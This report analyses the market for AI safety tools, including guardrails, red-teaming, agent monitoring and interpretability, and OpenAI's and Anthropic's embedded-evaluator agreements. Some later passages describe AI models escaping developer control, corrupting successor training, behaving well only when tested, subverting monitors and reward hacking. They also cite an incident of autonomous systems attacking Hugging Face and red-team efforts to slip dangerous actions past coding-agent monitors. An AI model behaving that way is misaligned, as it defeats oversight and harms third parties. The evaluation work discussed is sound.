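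A lab can detect some misuse that an outside guardrail can't. If a thief steals the password-like key that the bank's software uses to call Claude, the thief can bypass the bank's application and any filter inside it, but Anthropic still sees the requests. The bank's own monitoring can detect other problems, such as an agent freezing the wrong customer's card, where the lab may see only a valid instruction. A careful bank might therefore want both.

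The cloud providers' guardrails are closer substitutes for independent vendors' products, because the clouds rent out models from several labs. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocks harmful content and topics the customer has listed, masks personal data, and checks whether an answer matches the documents it should be based on. Since 2024 it has also been able to check text from models that run outside Amazon's cloud. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its content filter to 15 cents per thousand units of text, each up to 1,000 characters long. If the bank's agent exchanges a million short messages and a million short replies a month, the filter costs $300 at that price. Other types of check cost extra, but an outside vendor charging thousands of dollars a month would still have to catch a lot that Amazon's filter misses to justify its price.

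Google sells a similar service called Model Armor, which looks for jailbreaks, sensitive data and dangerous links. It works with other companies' models and on other clouds. Google charges by the amount of text after a free monthly allowance. Google's Gemini models also have adjustable filters at no extra charge. Microsoft runs a filter by default on the OpenAI models it hosts, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off completely. Microsoft also sells Azure AI Content Safety, which can check text from any model, and charges for it by volume.

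Much of the large companies' testing software can also test other labs' models. Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, and Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, are free and open. In Petri, an AI agent holds long conversations with the model under test, and another model scores them for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to compare its models with its competitors'.

An outside vendor can't assume that working with several labs' models will set it apart. Tools that read only text, such as filters and most test software, usually work with any model, whoever supplies them, but tools that depend on a lab's own records or its model's internals usually don't. The cloud companies that supply safety tools aren't neutral, though. Google makes Gemini, Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

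### Security companies as buyers

The table lists the main deals by announcement date. It includes Meta's stake in Scale AI and the two cases in which a lab hired a team without buying the company's technology. It leaves out Neptune and Wiz, whose main products serve other purposes.

| Firm | Tool | Buyer | Date | Price | Buyer makes frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Testing and guardrail | Cisco | August 2024 | Undisclosed | No |
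| Context.ai | Evaluation | OpenAI (team only) | April 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Protect AI | Testing, scanning and guardrail | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Over $500m, reported | No |
| Scale AI | Training data and evaluation | Meta (49% stake) | June 2025 | $14.3bn | Yes |
| Invariant Labs | Agent guardrail | Snyk | June 2025 | Undisclosed | No |
| Prompt Security | Guardrail and monitoring | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250m, reported | No |
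| Humanloop | Evaluation | Anthropic (team only) | August 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes |
| CalypsoAI | Testing and guardrail | F5 | September 2025 | $180m | No |
| Lakera | Guardrail | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300m, reported | No |
| Pangea | Guardrail | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260m | No |
| SPLX | Testing | Zscaler | November 2025 | Undisclosed | No |
| Acuvity | Monitoring and guardrail | Proofpoint | February 2026 | Undisclosed | No |
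| Promptfoo | Testing | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Enkrypt AI | Testing and guardrail | Anaconda | August 2026 | Undisclosed | No |
| Haize Labs | Testing, guardrail and monitoring | Beacon | September 2026 | Undisclosed | No |
| Opaque Systems | Confidential computing | Anthropic | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | Monitoring; testing | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | $495m for both, reported | No |

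Of the 18 firms in the table, frontier labs took over or bought into five, and security and networking companies bought eleven. This fits the finding that complementors buy one another much more often than platform owners buy them. So many acquisitions are also normal for the security industry, where mergers are frequent. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 deals in October 2026, and the companies behind the most significant ones included Anthropic and Cohere, another model developer.

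The labs and the security companies bought different things. Four of the labs' five deals involved evaluation, and none involved a company that mainly sold guardrails. This is probably because a lab can make an adequate guardrail from a model it already has, while a security company has thousands of business customers asking for protection and no AI product to sell them. Five deals are too few to be sure of this, and the pattern would weaken if Google or OpenAI bought even one guardrail company.

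Several buyers have since added the start-ups' tools to larger products. Cisco used Robust Intelligence's technology in AI Defense, and Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's into Prisma AIRS. CrowdStrike plans to use Fiddler and Dreadnode to add tools to its Falcon platform that monitor agents, test them before launch and shut them down while they are running (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*). The deal, for a reported $495M, was still pending on 3 November (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

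A small guardrail company therefore competes with two kinds of bundle, since a bank can get a filter with its model from a lab or cloud provider, or from the company that already protects its laptops. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects several kinds of AI security product to become part of larger platforms (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). The bank still has some choice under this kind of consolidation, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with each other.

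The remaining two buyers were neither labs nor security companies. Anaconda, which distributes software for programming in Python, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance checks to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). The sale of Haize Labs may be the bigger loss to the market. Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*, reports that Haize had done red teaming for frontier labs and sold evaluation and monitoring software to large businesses. Its buyer, Beacon, is a Toronto holding company that owns 45 software firms serving customers such as campgrounds and construction companies. Haize's team is now Beacon's research group, and its chief executive leads work on an AI system for Beacon's firms, so the frontier labs appear to have lost an outside tester.

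The known prices also suggest that the labs value some kinds of safety work far more than others. Six purchases by security companies have disclosed or reported prices, which total about $2 billion. They covered seven start-ups, most of which sold guardrails, monitoring or both. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than twice that total for one company, Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

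## Which guardrail and monitoring vendors can survive as separate businesses?

A safety tool that works with every lab's models is most useful to a business that uses models from several labs, and most large businesses now do. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies, in which 81% of the companies used three or more families of models in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The survey did not use a random sample, and its publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI.

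Usage records also suggest that many companies use more than one AI supplier. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that just over 70% of the company's AI customers run three or more models, though these could all come from one lab. Okta, whose software signs employees in to their applications, found that most of the more than 20,000 organisations it examined used AI products from more than one company in June 2026. It counted Microsoft and OpenAI separately, even though Microsoft's Copilot has run largely on OpenAI's models. In a poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, a software company that benefits from such a trend, 81% expected to rely on at least two model providers in 2026.

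These figures probably overstate the demand for one tool that covers everything. Wang and colleagues found that businesses choose different labs for different jobs, with OpenAI ahead in customer support and Anthropic in software development. Those jobs need different rules, since the bank has to stop its customer-service agent from giving investment advice and its programmers' agent from deleting a database. A shared guardrail saves work only where the same rules apply to several models, as they would if the bank sent easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model from another lab.

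### When an outside guardrail costs less

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose a business spends $40,000 a year in staff time to write, test and update one set of guardrail rules. Each lab's guardrail is free but works only with that lab's models, so a business that uses models from three labs needs three sets of rules. An outside vendor charges $60,000 a year for a guardrail that applies one set of rules to every model. The business also spends $5,000 a year per model to connect the vendor's guardrail and check that the rules still work. A cloud provider charges $10,000 a year for a more basic filter that works the same way.

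| Yearly cost | One model | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's free guardrail | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Outside vendor's guardrail | $105,000 | $110,000 | $115,000 |
| Cloud provider's filter | $55,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |

A business with one model would pay $65,000 more for the outside guardrail than for the free one. Each extra model adds $40,000 to the cost of the free guardrails but only $5,000 to the cost of the outside one, so the outside guardrail is cheaper for a business with three or more models.

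The outside guardrail is cheaper by only $5,000, and small changes reverse the result. If staff could reuse half of the first set of rules for the other two models, the free guardrails would cost $80,000. If AI agents halved all the staff time in the example, the outside guardrail would be cheaper only if the business used at least five models. Some labs' tools, such as OpenAI's guardrail library, also work with other companies' models, so a business using one would not need three sets of rules.

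The cloud provider's filter is a bigger problem for the vendor, because it also covers all three models and costs $50,000 a year less. If a serious failure costs the business $500,000, the vendor's guardrail would have to prevent one more failure every ten years than the filter does to justify its higher price. A customer would struggle to confirm that from a short trial.

A large company might still pay, because these sums are small next to its other AI spending. The companies in Wang and colleagues' survey each spent about $7 million a year on language models, so even the extra $65,000 for a business with one model would add less than 1%. The free guardrail is the only realistic choice for the dental practice with a chatbot on its website.

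### How a lab can hurt a vendor without competing with it

Many vendors pay to use the labs' models, for instance to judge whether an answer breaks a rule, and must follow the labs' terms. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, and OpenAI's barred them from using its models' output to develop competing models. A company that trained its filter on a lab's answers could violate such terms, particularly once the lab sold its own filter. OpenAI's terms of use also forbade people to bypass its safety measures, which red-teaming tools try to do. OpenAI now owns such a tool, so it evidently tolerates some of this testing, but that doesn't give other vendors a right to continue it.

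A lab can also hide text that would help an outside company monitor its models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps sometimes reveal why an agent did something. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of these steps and warned some people who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access. OpenAI said this was partly to keep rivals from copying the model. But the lab's own monitor can read the full reasoning, and an outside company's can't. Symantec feared a similar disadvantage, that only Microsoft's security products would be able to reach the Windows kernel.

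Changes to a lab's interface make work for vendors even when the lab means no harm. In August 2025 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, which many developers had used to build agents. Every monitoring company that read records from it had to support the replacement. Vendors also have to test their products on each new model while customers keep using the old ones. Datadog found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026.

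Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can make in a given time, affect testing tools most because these tools send thousands of attacks in a short period. In the same month, Datadog recorded nearly 8.4 million requests that failed because of these limits, almost a third of all errors. The limits mostly reflect a shortage of computing power. Nothing in Datadog's figures suggests that labs aim them at safety vendors, but a lab can exempt its own tools.

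The most drastic step a lab can take is to cut off a company's access to its models. Windsurf made a popular AI coding program, and many of its users chose Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Press reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Windsurf let users connect through their own Anthropic accounts and offered them Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's purchase fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July, and Anthropic restored its access.

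Windsurf's experience suggests that a vendor can lose a supplier within days because of a rumour about its next owner, but it is weaker evidence about safety tools. Windsurf resold Claude in large quantities, while a guardrail company that checks the bank's messages doesn't resell Claude, and the bank has its own account. Windsurf also hadn't published anything unwelcome about Anthropic. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August, it said it would still allow OpenAI to run benchmarks and safety evaluations, so it seems to have thought blocking those would look bad.

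A vendor can reduce this risk by not depending on one lab's model. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents. According to *Announcing Watcher Live*, customers can choose which companies' models do the checking, and large customers can use models they run themselves. A vendor that offers this choice could survive losing access to any one lab's models, though its detection might become somewhat worse.

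### Few survivors or many?

Buyers' stated preferences give some reason for pessimism about independent vendors. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65% of companies preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, because they trusted it, it fitted their existing systems and it was simple to buy. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the companies that make them, up from about 40% in March 2024. Outside vendors benefit when buyers distrust the labs, and that distrust seems to be shrinking.

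The labs can also afford to give safety tools away indefinitely. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in September 2026 and Anthropic's reportedly at more than $65 billion. *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control* (Blake, 2026) counts about $410 million of investment in AI governance companies between early September and early November, in 15 deals. Customers may not even need a lab to make the tool. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the computing company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that Modal uses frontier models to replace part of the work of expensive outside security consultants. On this view, investors' money keeps many vendors alive for a few years, and then they sell themselves or change their business.

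A vendor may be able to survive without beating the labs. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in a high figure, expects the market for monitoring and evaluating AI applications to exceed $10 billion a year by 2030. A vendor with 100 employees might survive on $30 million a year, or 0.3% of $10 billion. Labs also have little reason to make their tools work as well with rivals' products as with their own. A business that wants to know what its staff paste into Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT is unlikely to ask the maker of one to monitor the other two. *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools* (Riley, 2026) describes an investment in a company that works across these products.

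Optimists have a strong case that vendors can survive as separate businesses if their products have to cover several companies' systems at once, but a weak case if the products only analyze a piece of text.

### Testing tools used before release

A tool that tests the bank's application needs so little from the lab that the lab can't easily block it, but this also means anyone can build one. Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, is free and works with rivals' models. Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* reports that Google has built evaluation into its platform for business agents, with more than 20 ready-made measures. Sacra expects such built-in tools to win the customers who use only one supplier, and outside vendors to keep those who need to compare models, want better automated graders, or want to keep checking answers after launch.

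Patronus AI began in 2023 by selling evaluation, but in June 2026 it raised $50 million to build simulated workplaces in which agents practise long tasks and learn from their failures (*Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World's Intelligence*). Glenn Solomon, an investor in Patronus, told The Next Web (2026) that virtually every frontier lab was a customer, and the company's revenue had grown fifteenfold in a year. In *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* (Solomon and Cahana, 2026), Solomon and a colleague explain the change by saying that simulations improve the models themselves, and so every product built on them.

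Patronus is thriving, but its main business has shifted from helping customers check AI models to helping labs train them. Similarly, some developers turned to other kinds of app after Apple built a file manager into the iPhone. A count of surviving companies would include Patronus without showing that its main business had changed.

Gray Swan has kept testing as its core business. It runs a continuous competition, the Arena, in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) says the competition has produced more than a million realistic attacks, which the company uses to train an automated attacker and a guardrail. Free software can't easily match that supply of attacks, which labs also value. Eleven recent system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models, cite Gray Swan's tests.

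Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026. Madrona, one of the investors, says in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in two quarters, but doesn't give the starting figure. Madrona also lists five big AI developers among Gray Swan's customers. The company had only a little over 20 customers, so a large part of its income may come from companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties help Gray Swan survive as a business, but they also give its other customers a reason to ask how freely it can criticise AI developers.

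Few laws require businesses to hire an outside tester. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, but a 2024 study of 391 employers found only 18 that had published one. The EU's AI Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Customer demand may matter sooner than regulation. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* reports that corporate security teams have begun to expect the kind of testing that labs describe in system cards. However, Wing has invested in Gray Swan, and companies that want testing may not hire an outside firm to do it.

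Companies that sell only the software for running tests probably won't last, because good free versions exist and switching takes little work. A few companies that supply new attacks, industry expertise or trusted comparisons of several labs' models should survive, though their best customers may be the labs.

### Guardrails

Guardrail makers also need little access, but they have to show that their product is better than what comes with the model, which looks hard given the published comparisons.

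*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text, on prompts and answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The four best had F1 scores of 84.9, 84.8, 83.2 and 82.8 out of 100. An F1 score is high only if a model catches most of the harmful text and raises few false alarms. Differences that small would be hard for a customer to notice. The four models differed more in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy, which matters to a bank deciding which messages a person should review.

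*Omni-UBench* (2026) compared guardrails on several kinds of content at once, not only text. Two of the three best were general-purpose models without special training for the job. The top one, MiMo-V2.5, scored 91.9 for safety, usefulness and reliability combined, against 86.0 for the best specialised guardrail. Larger models generally did better. A lab that already runs a large model can therefore make a good filter by prompting that model, and each new model it releases is likely to improve the filter at no extra cost.

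Neither study tested the finished products of companies such as Lakera or Amazon, or a rule as specific as a bank's ban on investment advice. Specialised guardrails also tend to be small, which makes them faster and cheaper to run on every message. Flexibility may be a better selling point than accuracy. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), by the makers of the free guardrail of that name, points out that customers can change its policy with each request and that OpenAI's moderation service doesn't allow this. But OpenAI's newer safeguard models do follow a policy that the customer writes, so OpenGuardrails soon lost that advantage.

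Customers may also be using guardrails to block very little. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reported that vendors at the RSA Conference, a large industry event, said their customers mostly ran these products in monitoring mode. A false alarm in that mode just adds a line to a log, while in blocking mode it stops one of the buyer's own paying customers from getting an answer. Until buyers trust guardrails to block, they have little reason to pay much more for a slightly more accurate one.

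Investors still fund new entrants. SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M to help companies secure and monitor AI* (2026) lists an OpenAI executive and an OpenAI co-founder now at Anthropic among the investors in one guardrail start-up. But no general law requires businesses to buy their filters from a company other than their model supplier. Of the four kinds of vendor, those that sell only guardrails seem the least likely to stay separate. Guardrails will survive inside security companies' products, and a few specialists may last by writing and maintaining rules for industries such as banking or medicine, where customers would pay mainly for expertise.

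### Logging and monitoring of agents

A monitoring product becomes harder to replace as it collects more records. Once a bank has a year of records from agents built on three labs' models, its staff can compare a new agent with an old one and trace a wrong payment through several systems. No single lab has all those records. The same advantage helped Datadog grow alongside cloud providers' own monitoring tools.

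Investors and buyers have paid more for monitoring vendors than for makers of guardrails. Axios (2026) reported that Braintrust, which makes monitoring and evaluation software, raised $80 million in February at a valuation of $800 million. LangChain gives developers free software for building agents and sells LangSmith, which tests and monitors them. According to Sacra, LangChain was worth $1.25 billion in October 2025 and $3 billion in November 2026. The company says more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern agents on LangSmith (TrustList, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*).

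High valuations also attract buyers. Dynatrace (2026) agreed in August to pay $915 million for Arize, whose software records what agents do and scores the quality of their answers. Dynatrace expects the purchase to add about two percentage points to the growth of its recurring revenue, which Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* puts at $2.14 billion. That implies Arize brings in very roughly $40 million a year, so the price is more than 20 times its revenue, an offer few founders would refuse. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* says most large monitoring companies, including Datadog and Cisco's Splunk, have also added tools for AI agents, and predicts that customers will reconsider this year's choices within two years.

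Some sellers that remain separate still have ties to a lab. CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, led LangChain's latest funding round. A minority stake doesn't let Google direct LangChain the way OpenAI can direct Promptfoo, but the bank might still ask what information the fund receives.

The labs' own monitors are strongest for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that decides whether the agent's next action should go ahead, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic review. Apollo Research's Watcher does the same job from outside. *Watcher is now self-serve* says it scores every action as it happens and stops dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or publishing private code. A tool like this needs a way to intervene before the agent acts. Claude Code has offered a connection for this since 2025, but Anthropic decides what the connection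 covers.

Apollo also works with the companies it competes against. It tried to get dangerous actions past Claude Code's auto mode in a pilot project with Anthropic, which it described in July 2026, and past Codex's review in another with OpenAI that September. Apollo Research says OpenAI is working with it to fix the weaknesses it found. This work probably taught Apollo a lot about how monitors fail, and it suggests that the two labs didn't see a small rival as much of a threat. Apollo has since moved most of that effort to evaluations inside the labs. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as a duty to its shareholders, and it has given Watcher a separate product team (Apollo Research (2026)). Apollo could survive without Watcher, so its survival wouldn't prove that there is a market for outside monitors.

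The AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to keep logs, but they may use the lab's software to do it. Monitoring still has the best commercial prospects of the four. Several companies should survive, mostly large firms that also monitor ordinary software, plus perhaps two or three specialists. But if businesses move most of their agents to platforms like OpenAI's Frontier, where the lab controls the records, outside monitors could lose their best customers even if the labs' own monitoring products don't improve.

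### Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools need a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or at least a record of the activity those numbers produce. Only the lab has these for a closed model, so a bank that rents one can't give an outside interpretability company the access it needs. Using several labs or giving the company permission hardly helps.

That leaves open-weight models, which anyone can download, and organisations that train their own. Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, on a model trained on DNA, partly to find out what the model has learned about biology. It also sells a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. But Wang and colleagues found that large businesses' preference for closed models had risen steadily since 2024, and that these businesses were adapting models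 less and relying more on better instructions.

Goodfire has the money to wait for a larger market, having raised $150 million in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). It faces free competition on only some models. Google publishes interpretability tools for its open Gemma models, but a business that pays for access to a closed model generally can't get such tools for it, even by paying more. No rule requires labs or their customers to buy interpretability tools from outside vendors.

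One or two interpretability companies can probably last for some years by selling to scientists and developers of open models, or by working for the labs. But even Goodfire, which has ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, can examine a closed frontier model only if the lab that owns it agrees.

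## Can evaluators stay independent when the lab controls their access?

A lab can weaken an evaluator of unreleased models just by showing it less. Weakening a guardrail company takes more, because the lab has to build a rival, buy the company or interfere with its product. Only the lab can let the evaluator test an unreleased model, read its training records or question the engineers who built it. The lab has little reason to drive the evaluator out of business, because it benefits from the reassurance an outside report gives people. An evaluator can therefore have secure funding, a full staff and a growing reputation while the lab decides what the evaluator can find out.

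### The case for working inside the lab

Outside evaluators used to do most of their work shortly before a model's release, on the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered areas such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint misses too much. A model could do some of the worst damage inside the company long before release, for instance by running copies of itself outside the company's control or corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company behaves, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to alarms. And a model may recognise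 that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

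Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to do this work itself, so it benefits if people accept the argument. But the point about timing still holds, because even if testing the finished model had revealed the same tendency, it would have done so only after the attack.

Working inside the lab makes the evaluator more dependent on it. Anyone with an account can test a released model, so an evaluator testing one can continue with fewer tools after falling out with the lab. An embedded evaluator gets its checkpoints and logs from the lab, and usually its laptop and desk. If the lab withdraws these partway through a study, the evaluator can't finish it or check later whether the lab fixed the faults the evaluator had found.

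### Six agreements

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and attacks the essay. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an example, and compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

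Anthropic announced its first agreement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Four days later OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In October METR's staff began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

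The table compares the main terms, with a dash where there is no firm detail. Anthropic's terms come mostly from its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's come from its own announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

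| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Who pays | Who approves staff | Redaction rights | Limits on publication | Route for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | No fee for its autumn assessment, but free use of models | – | Anthropic can remove some non-public information | Redacted material; no veto over reports | METR can disclose redactions |
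| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Like an employee's in the September plan; less than METR's by October | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic | – | Unsettled in September | Tighter than METR's | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, records and staff; in dispute | Four months | – | – | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | Staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish itself | OpenAI's procedure; Apollo can explain its limits publicly |
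| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | – | – | – | OpenAI can remove confidential information | – | OpenAI's procedure |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | – | – | – | OpenAI can remove confidential information | – | OpenAI's procedure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Any result on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

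Transluce has published the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose). OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

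The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Apollo argues for embedding because of the danger from models that the public can't yet use, but Transluce isn't allowed to tell the public anything it learns about them. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI and Transluce both treat as independent oversight. That committee might act on a bad result, but the bank choosing a model, its insurer and its regulator would not hear of it.

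METR has more freedom within its task at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model tries things and receives rewards. METR sets its own priorities and can query the relevant checkpoints. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second study, in which METR would examine how well OpenAI's monitors work.

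Goodfire's researchers will instead examine model internals to help monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company hired to help engineers fix a model is not well placed to tell outsiders whether the fixes worked.

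### What Altman promised and what OpenAI signed

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show an evaluator which problems staff were worried about before anyone had written a formal report.

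OpenAI defends the agreements as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing its safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce's agreement partly supports that expectation, because both sides intend a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

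Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to invite credible outsiders in. But he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Anthropic describes the Accord as asking for a partnership with outside evaluators, which OpenAI now has. OpenAI has so far fallen short of the pledge Altman made in September.

Within three weeks, one of the evaluators, Apollo, complained that OpenAI was narrowing even the signed terms. Apollo's six staff were to assess four claims over four months: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex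 Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Under that interpretation, Apollo could perhaps judge some of the claim about training, but it could say almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion in use inside OpenAI.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access OpenAI had intended to give. Talks were still going on, and more access may follow. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI's announcement had offered Apollo selected public and unreleased "models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. The word "selected" lets OpenAI choose which ones, but the offer is still hard to read as one part of one model's training. Nightingale also concluded, in a memo that Faisal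 quotes, that the access fell short of the announcement and was too little to assess Apollo's four claims.

Meinke could complain in public because Apollo had negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without them, readers of Apollo's eventual report might have assumed it had seen everything it asked for. An evaluator that uses such rights can still strain its relationship with the lab. Chen said OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks, and an evaluator that will need the same people's approval again has to take that into account.

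An evaluator that works with several labs can better withstand a dispute with one of them. Apollo has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR is embedded at both. But this protects evaluators less than it protects a seller of guardrails, which can replace a lost customer with a similar one. If OpenAI shut Apollo out, more work at Anthropic would keep Apollo's staff employed but would reveal nothing about OpenAI's models.

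### Talking to the lab's employees

An engineer may know about problems that nobody has written down, such as a monitor that often fails at weekends or alerts that colleagues stopped reading months ago. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with lab staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to others. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it (which OpenAI calls attestation) or they establish it from other evidence.

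Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days in October. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can look for the gap and publish if it finds one. If it doesn't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do real harm. How much it restricts Apollo depends heavily on how many records Apollo can check for itself, which is the subject of its dispute with OpenAI.

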